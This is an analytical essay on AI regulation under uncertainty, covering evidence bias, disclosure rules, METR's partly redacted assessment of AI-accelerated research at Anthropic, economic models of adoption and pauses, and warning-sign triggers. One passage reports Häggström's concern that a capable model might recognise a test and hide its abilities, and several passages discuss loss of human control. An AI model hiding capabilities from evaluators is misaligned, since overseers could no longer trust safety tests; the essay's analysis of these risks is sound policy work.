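New kinds of failure leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Those nine successes proved very little about its safety, because even a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on each launch would complete nine missions in a row about 5% of the time.

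The people who produce the evidence are another source of bias. A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers found far more appeals to performance than to users' rights or ethical principles. Researchers come from a few countries and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. Many also depend on the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023, and most of the computer science professors in another study had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

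Casper and colleagues think a community that benefits from AI will tend to highlight its advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor start from a similar fact but reach the opposite conclusion, that people who believe AI is immensely powerful may also overestimate its dangers. Both could be right, because a researcher might publish mostly flattering test results and still estimate a high probability of extinction in a survey.

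### The comparison with tobacco

Casper and colleagues argue that industries facing regulation tend to "deny and delay", as cigarette companies did, and they invite readers to guess the sources of three statements that are hard to tell apart. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In their letter about SB 1047, Lofgren and others complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

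The game shows that this language can serve as an excuse, but not that it is one in this case. People with good reasons to wait would say the same things, as opponents of the saccharin ban did. Also, by 1965 the US Surgeon General had said publicly that smoking caused lung cancer, while nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence that AI would kill large numbers of people.

The more useful lesson from tobacco is about the demand for proof. S. J. Green ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign before turning against the company. He later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay", and that decisions should be based on what is reasonable in the circumstances.

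### Rules that limit and rules that inform

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how developers do their work and mostly require them to document it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because that rule would produce the missing evidence.

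The earlier two-period example, with prevention at 30 units and an even chance of 100 units of harm, shows why. Suppose that 10 units of the harm become unavoidable during the wait. If evidence has only a one-in-five chance of arriving, waiting costs 32 units on average, so the government should pay for prevention now. If a disclosure rule raises that chance to four in five, waiting costs only 23 units and becomes the better choice. The rule is then worth up to 7 units, the difference between waiting and paying for prevention now. People who want to wait for evidence should therefore be the strongest supporters of rules that produce it.

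Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would have to:

- register their most capable models and describe their intended uses
- assess the risks, and let an independent party assess them too
- document their security, their computing power and how they would shut a model down
- monitor models after release and report serious incidents

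The remaining measures include labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and a power for courts to compare one company's documents with its competitors'. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures as of February 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted one, which was to set up a government institute.

SB 1047 contained both kinds of measure. Its safety plans and audits would have produced information, while its ban on unreasonably risky models would have limited what companies could release. SB 53 kept much of the information-gathering and dropped the ban. Newsom's complaint about using size and cost as a threshold is also much weaker against a law that only requires information, because a badly chosen threshold then makes a few companies fill in unnecessary forms, whereas under a ban it could block a harmless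 product.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory disclosure because written records can be used against a company in court. A guide for businesses warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in a lawsuit. Companies therefore have a reason not to document their risks unless they are required to. Casper and colleagues expect developers to compete on safety if all of them must keep records that courts and the public can examine.

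### Burden and the slippery slope

One objection is that 15 new duties would be a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues answer that documentation is much less burdensome than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for the largest companies, but a small developer with no compliance staff would find the same duties much harder. That is a reason to exempt small developers, as both Californian bills did. An outside assessment can also work like a ban if a company may not release its model until the assessor has finished.

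Another objection is that information rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that any later rules would come from people acting on what they had learned, and that it would be odd to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses. They are right that evidence shouldn't be withheld because it might persuade people. But a company may reasonably fear that opponents will quote its most worrying documents and leave out the rest. Broad disclosure that includes reassuring results would help.

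### Accusations of doubt and of hype

Each side accuses the other of having something to gain. Bengio says that those who oppose regulation often have a financial interest in racing ahead, and that the industry's lobbyists have weakened or blocked laws in many countries. AI companies, like oil companies before them, do not bear the risk they create for everyone else. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had ties to AI businesses that the original article did not disclose. They included a vice-president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. A note added later disclosed that several had unlisted affiliations, but not what these were.

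These authors should have disclosed their interests, but their failure to do so does not make the article wrong. By Casper and colleagues' own count, most of the group had no undisclosed ties of this kind. Narayanan was also one of the 17, and he and Kapoor have explained their reasoning in enough detail for anyone to check.

The opposite accusation is that companies exaggerate the danger. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, openly available models. In 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Describing a product as dangerous can also make it sound powerful, which may appeal to investors. Much research on AI safety depends on donors who worry about catastrophe, so researchers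 have some incentive to keep them worried.

SB 1047 is a partial test of the claim that the biggest AI companies want strict rules to keep out rivals. If they did, they should have supported the bill, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The bill would also have done little to hold back small competitors, because it covered only very expensive models. Licensing would be a more effective way to keep them out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing powerful models in 2023, but by 2025 he was warning the Senate against making companies seek approval before release.

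So there is better evidence that large companies resist costly rules than that they seek them out, though one bill cannot settle the matter. Some people have also given warnings against their own interests. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (The company later let former employees keep their shares.)

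### What Anthropic showed METR

Outsiders could check both accusations more easily if they could see the information the companies have. The most detailed attempt so far to make this possible concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. If the speedup is large, each generation of models could help build the next one faster, leaving governments less time to learn and respond.

From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied this question inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The table compares the recent rate of improvement with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

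| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had hardly sped up except for one jump.

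In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public cannot see most of the reasons for METR's judgement. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

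### A threshold of two

The exact figure matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In the public version of a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),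 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, the decision depends on the burden of proof. A regulator who needed 95% confidence that progress had doubled before acting would do nothing, while one who needed 95% confidence that it had not doubled before holding off would act. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted material, thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, the company said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

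Outsiders had found the company's published reasoning inadequate before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect here because cigarette companies denied what their own scientists knew, whereas Anthropic gave METR access and broadly agrees with its findings. Anthropic's reason for secrecy could also be sincere, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might accelerate the whole industry. But the secrecy protects its commercial lead, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the withheld material is dangerous to share.

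Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked for METR's full report on 27 November. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking to see it in confidence by 11 December. That request is difficult to refuse on safety grounds because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models, though a leak is always possible. In the United States, Mowshowitz has supported a call for Congress to subpoena the evidence.

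### The political position in late 2026

The British government has not committed to a position. In September, Byrne's committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence (UK Parliament, 2026). Its proposed questions included whether safety tests and incident reports should be compulsory. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Byrne the next day that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

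US President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. Casper and colleagues warned at the time that this might permanently stall a proposed rule that would have produced evidence by making developers report on their models and computing power.

Trump's remarks on AI's risks changed during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he created a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign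 leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Calling the danger a hoax is a claim about evidence, and it implies that expected harm is close to zero. The condition about China reflects a concern that rules would mean falling behind, which stronger evidence of danger would not outweigh unless the danger was large enough to justify that loss.

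## Whether the results from climate economics carry over to AI

Economists developed much of the theory of acting under uncertainty with climate change in mind. Each result holds only under certain conditions, and AI meets some of them but not others.

### Does damage from AI accelerate?

Lewandowsky's argument depends on the hazard being measurable and the damage accelerating as the hazard grows. Scientists measure warming in degrees, and economists have published dozens of estimates of what it would cost. There is no agreed unit for the hazard from AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly society should adopt AI, but acknowledges "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the figures the model requires.

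People usually leave out the damage curve when they discuss the most feared outcome, a permanent loss of human control. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) treats it as an event that either happens or does not, and asks how high a probability we should accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Wider disagreement about the probability of losing control does not raise expected harm unless the average estimate rises, as with the engineers who disagreed about the dam.

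Häggström warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk passes 50% after 35 releases. As with the dam's yearly risk, uncertainty about the risk per release lowers the total. If it is equally likely that every release carries no risk or that every release carries a 4% risk, the total risk over 35 releases is 38%.

Convexity can return in the relationship between safety research and risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models each further unit of safety knowledge as halving the hazard. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 16% without any research. If research is certain to halve it four times, the chance falls to 1%. If research is equally likely to halve it twice or six times, the chance is either 4% or 0.25%. The average is about 2.1%, so uncertainty about how well the research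 works roughly doubles the risk.

This is the same mathematics as Hunter's sea wall, where the number of floods falls exponentially as the wall gets higher. It has a limit, though. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H),

where H is the hazard added up over time. If research shrinks H exponentially, the probability is a convex function of research progress only while H is below 1, which means a probability below about 63%. Above that level, a disappointing result from research adds little to a risk that is already very high, so uncertainty about research can lower the average risk.

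Many other AI harms come in degrees. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment, and AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production. Damage from cyberattacks could well be convex. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that a failure in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure could spread quickly to other systems that people depend on for safety. Suppose a region has enough spare electricity to cover the loss of one power station but not two. Losing one for certain would do little harm, but an even chance of losing none or two could do a lot.

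The damage from unemployment may also grow faster than the number of jobs lost, since a labour market can absorb a few redundant workers more easily than millions. Disinformation may be different, because once people have stopped believing any video they see, further fakes may do little additional damage. These are guesses, as nobody has measured how such damage grows, so the case for convex AI damage is much weaker than for convex climate damage.

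### A reason to adopt AI slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for caution comes from learning and irreversibility, and doesn't require convex damage. They assume that damage is proportional to how capable AI is, and that society is neutral about risk.

In one economic model, each of many sectors can keep its old technology or switch to AI. AI's productivity grows faster, but AI may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an outcome called a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector that uses AI suffers damage, and some of them can't switch back.

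Society learns about this risk simply by waiting. The disaster, if there is going to be one, arrives at a random time that doesn't depend on how many sectors use AI. Each quiet year is therefore a little more evidence that AI is safe. Write μ for the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ for the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A sector should switch to AI once

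this year's gain from AI > μ × λ × η × (the loss from being unable to switch back),

where η is the probability that the sector can't switch back, and the loss covers all later years, with distant ones discounted.

In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to occur, and half of the sectors using AI would be unable to stop using AI. The damage in a sector would be between one and five times what AI produces there, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. The table applies their formulas to this example.

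| Years without a disaster | Probability that a disaster is still coming | Sectors that should use AI if it improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors that should use AI if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Adoption should start slowly and then speed up. It takes about 40 years to reach every sector at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

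Faster improvement in AI can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more capable AI would do more damage in a disaster, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up relatively little. But if a disaster would destroy less than AI produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman add that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage is a reason to wait longer, even when expected damage is small. Their reason is that society might be unable to switch back, whereas Lewandowsky's similar conclusion depends on the damage curve bending upwards.

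In this model, private companies would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using AI could slow them down, or a government could keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

The 40-year figure depends on how soon a disaster is assumed to arrive, so it is not a forecast. If a disaster would take five years on average to arrive instead of 20, the same formulas bring full adoption at the lower growth rate forward to about 21 years. The more basic weakness is the assumption that people learn about AI's harms equally fast whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, and they accept that using AI in a few sectors first might teach society more.

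### When using AI reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans drops that assumption. His model has two periods, and people discover harm only by using AI. The more widely they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

In an invented example, using AI everywhere brings 10 units of benefit per period. There is a 30% chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also does 35 units of damage per period. Using AI therefore loses half a unit per period on average, so a society that could not learn whether AI is harmful would not use it at all.

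Now suppose that using AI everywhere for one period is certain to reveal any harm, and that society can then stop. The expected loss in the first period is half a unit. The expected gain in the second is 7 units, because there is a 70% chance that AI proves safe and brings 10 units. Using AI at once therefore has an expected value of 6.5 units.

| How society discovers harm | Can it stop using AI? | Best first step | Expected value |
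|---|---|---|---|
| It can't | Either | Don't use AI | 0 |
| Only through use | Yes | Use AI everywhere | 6.5 |
| Only through use | No | Use AI in about half of the economy | 1.1 |
| Through research, without use | Either | Wait one period | 7 |

If society can't stop, an immediate rollout of AI everywhere would lose one unit on average, but a limited rollout is still worthwhile as an experiment. If research alone can find the harm, waiting for the results is better.

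Gans's general result for the case where society can stop is that it should use AI at once if the probability of harm is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where b is the benefit per period, d is the damage and δ is the weight on the second period. (Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which appears to be a slip.) Without learning, the limit would be b/d. With b at 10, d at 35 and equal weight on both periods, learning raises the limit from 29% to 44%.

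If AI use can't be stopped once it starts, the prospect of learning more about its risks makes optimists more cautious, because they might regret going ahead. It can make mild pessimists bolder, because they would never find out that they were wrong if they held back.

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about where evidence comes from, and each side is probably right about some harms. Laboratory tests can show whether a model will help someone make a poison, but they are much worse at showing how a new social media algorithm, Gans's example, will change people's behaviour once millions use it.

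Learning from use also requires that society survive the harms it learns from. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that resemble those of earlier technologies, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. If the harm is a permanent loss of control, the first clear sign of it might be the catastrophe itself, and society would have no second period in which to stop. The argument for faster adoption therefore does not extend to the risks that worry people like Häggström most.

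### Speed limits and risk ceilings

Researchers have since tried to combine the two kinds of learning in their models. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that can learn both by irreversibly expanding its technology and by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gains more than society from success or suffers less from harm.

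They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The limit caps how far the technology can expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns more. This works because a company that cares too little about harm will only go slower than the cap if it has a good reason, and society then has at least as much reason to want it to go slower. The regulator can therefore leave that choice to the company and only has to stop it from going too fast.

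The theorem gives the form of the rule, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and how anyone would enforce it. They also think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not done significant harm and building them has taught us a lot. What we have learned supports learning by doing. The lack of significant harm is weaker evidence, because a run of safe releases proves little about the risk of a rare disaster, as with the shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed.

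Companies face a similar choice on a smaller scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying AI throughout a business with waiting or running a small trial. Uncertainty can favour either waiting or a trial, but a trial is worth paying for only if it gives the company better options when it decides later.

Gan's model is about developers rather than users, and its main uncertainty is how much protection safety research provides. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% and, to prevent a rival from catching up, to delay AI development by no more than a year.

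The figures come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. At full speed, a developer would need 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe along the way would be 75%. By the end, the monthly hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, so the total is about 17 months.

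With a year's delay, the developer has 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone would take longer than that, and no policy could keep both promises.

If research is productive enough, the developer can work on safety first and then repeat its original development path. This takes less extra time than it seems, because computing power quadruples in a year. A developer that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the plan cuts the risk from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

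The order matters because a late pause can't undo the risk the developer has already taken. But the 75% is one group's judgement, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. The model is more useful for working out what a promise would require than for estimating the risk.

### Which mistakes can be undone

The case for waiting to learn depends on which mistakes a society can correct. For AI, governments and developers could make at least three.

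| Mistake | What people can undo | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| A needless rule | The rule itself, by repealing it | Money spent on compliance, and products that companies abandoned |
| A needless pause | The pause, by starting again | Deaths that AI would have prevented, and perhaps a lead over a rival |
| A harmful release | Access to a model that runs only on its developer's computers | Copies of a published model, and any loss of control |

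A needless rule is usually the easiest mistake to correct, but repealing it does not recover the inventions it discouraged people from pursuing. Gans cites research which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

A needless pause in AI development could do much more harm. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. Deaths caused by a needless delay in finding cures would also be irreversible, so irreversibility can count against a pause as well as for one.

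The losses from a pause and from a catastrophe can still differ greatly in size. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 100 years. A one-year pause would give up 1% of them, whereas a permanent catastrophe now would destroy them all, along with everything else. If we ignore what rivals might do, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If we discount future benefits by 4% a year, it has to lower the chance by about four points.

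Competition between developers makes it harder to calculate whether caution reduces the risk from AI. Suppose the leading developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pause for safety work would lower that to 6%. A less careful rival would have a 20% chance if it took the lead. The pause then reduces the total risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 29%. Climate policy has a milder version of this problem. When one country cuts its emissions, others may emit more, but the cut does not usually give them control of the outcome.

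This is a large part of the disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down rather than pausing fully. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers work, so it is not like a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

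Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. In July, the AI Futures Project had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

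Both sides accept that a unilateral pause could fail because of rivals. They disagree about how long the safety work would take and whether China would agree to a deal, and the mathematics of irreversibility can't settle either question.

### Rules triggered by warning signs

A middle course is to agree in advance on signs of danger and on what must happen when they appear. A developer might promise, for example, not to release a model that can help build a biological weapon until specific safeguards are in place. This keeps the option value of waiting, because nobody has to adopt the strictest measures until there is evidence that they are needed. It also settles the response before anyone knows which products it will delay.

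As Häggström describes OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, the company tested each model for dangerous abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting autonomously. It rated each area from low to critical, used the worst of the four ratings as the model's overall rating, and set rules for what it could do with a model at each level.

Häggström thinks such tests will fail when they matter most. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. The results would then be trustworthy only if the model were, which is what the tests were supposed to establish.

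Even an accurate warning can come too late. Suppose a dangerous ability appears six months after its warning sign. If measuring the sign takes three months, arguing about it takes two, and building the safeguard takes four, the safeguard will be ready three months after the ability appears. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* suggests that regulators may therefore need to act on interim test results.

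Another remedy is to act on a forecast of the sign. Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research is an example, because the company did not base it on observations of current models.

A forecast gives a developer more time to prepare, but it depends on the developer's own judgement, and a developer with a product to sell could choose a lower forecast. In this case, however, observation would not have settled the dispute, because METR's estimate was too imprecise.

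A good trigger for action does not require certainty, because a cheap safeguard against a large harm can be worth building while the harm is still improbable.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release or training of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a process that avoids arbitrary judgements. Lifland supports giving the government this authority but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, given how crude risk assessment still is. He prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. This limit would not require agreement on how dangerous a particular model is, but it would also slow research that turned out to be harmless.

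### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

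Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so better methods can keep accumulating during the delay.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Repeated waiting periods postpone automation more than a single delay does because they slow every round in which one model helps to build the next.

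Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones, the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

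The delay was also meant to allow six weeks of work on security and alignment, which could make the next model safer even if it arrives at almost the same time. Two or three days of postponed danger is therefore an incomplete measure of the delay's value. In Gan's scenario, a developer that devoted all of its computing power to safety for six weeks would cut the hazard by about 28%, which is a rough upper limit on what such work might achieve. Anthropic continued its other research and kept serving customers, so by this measure it would have achieved less.
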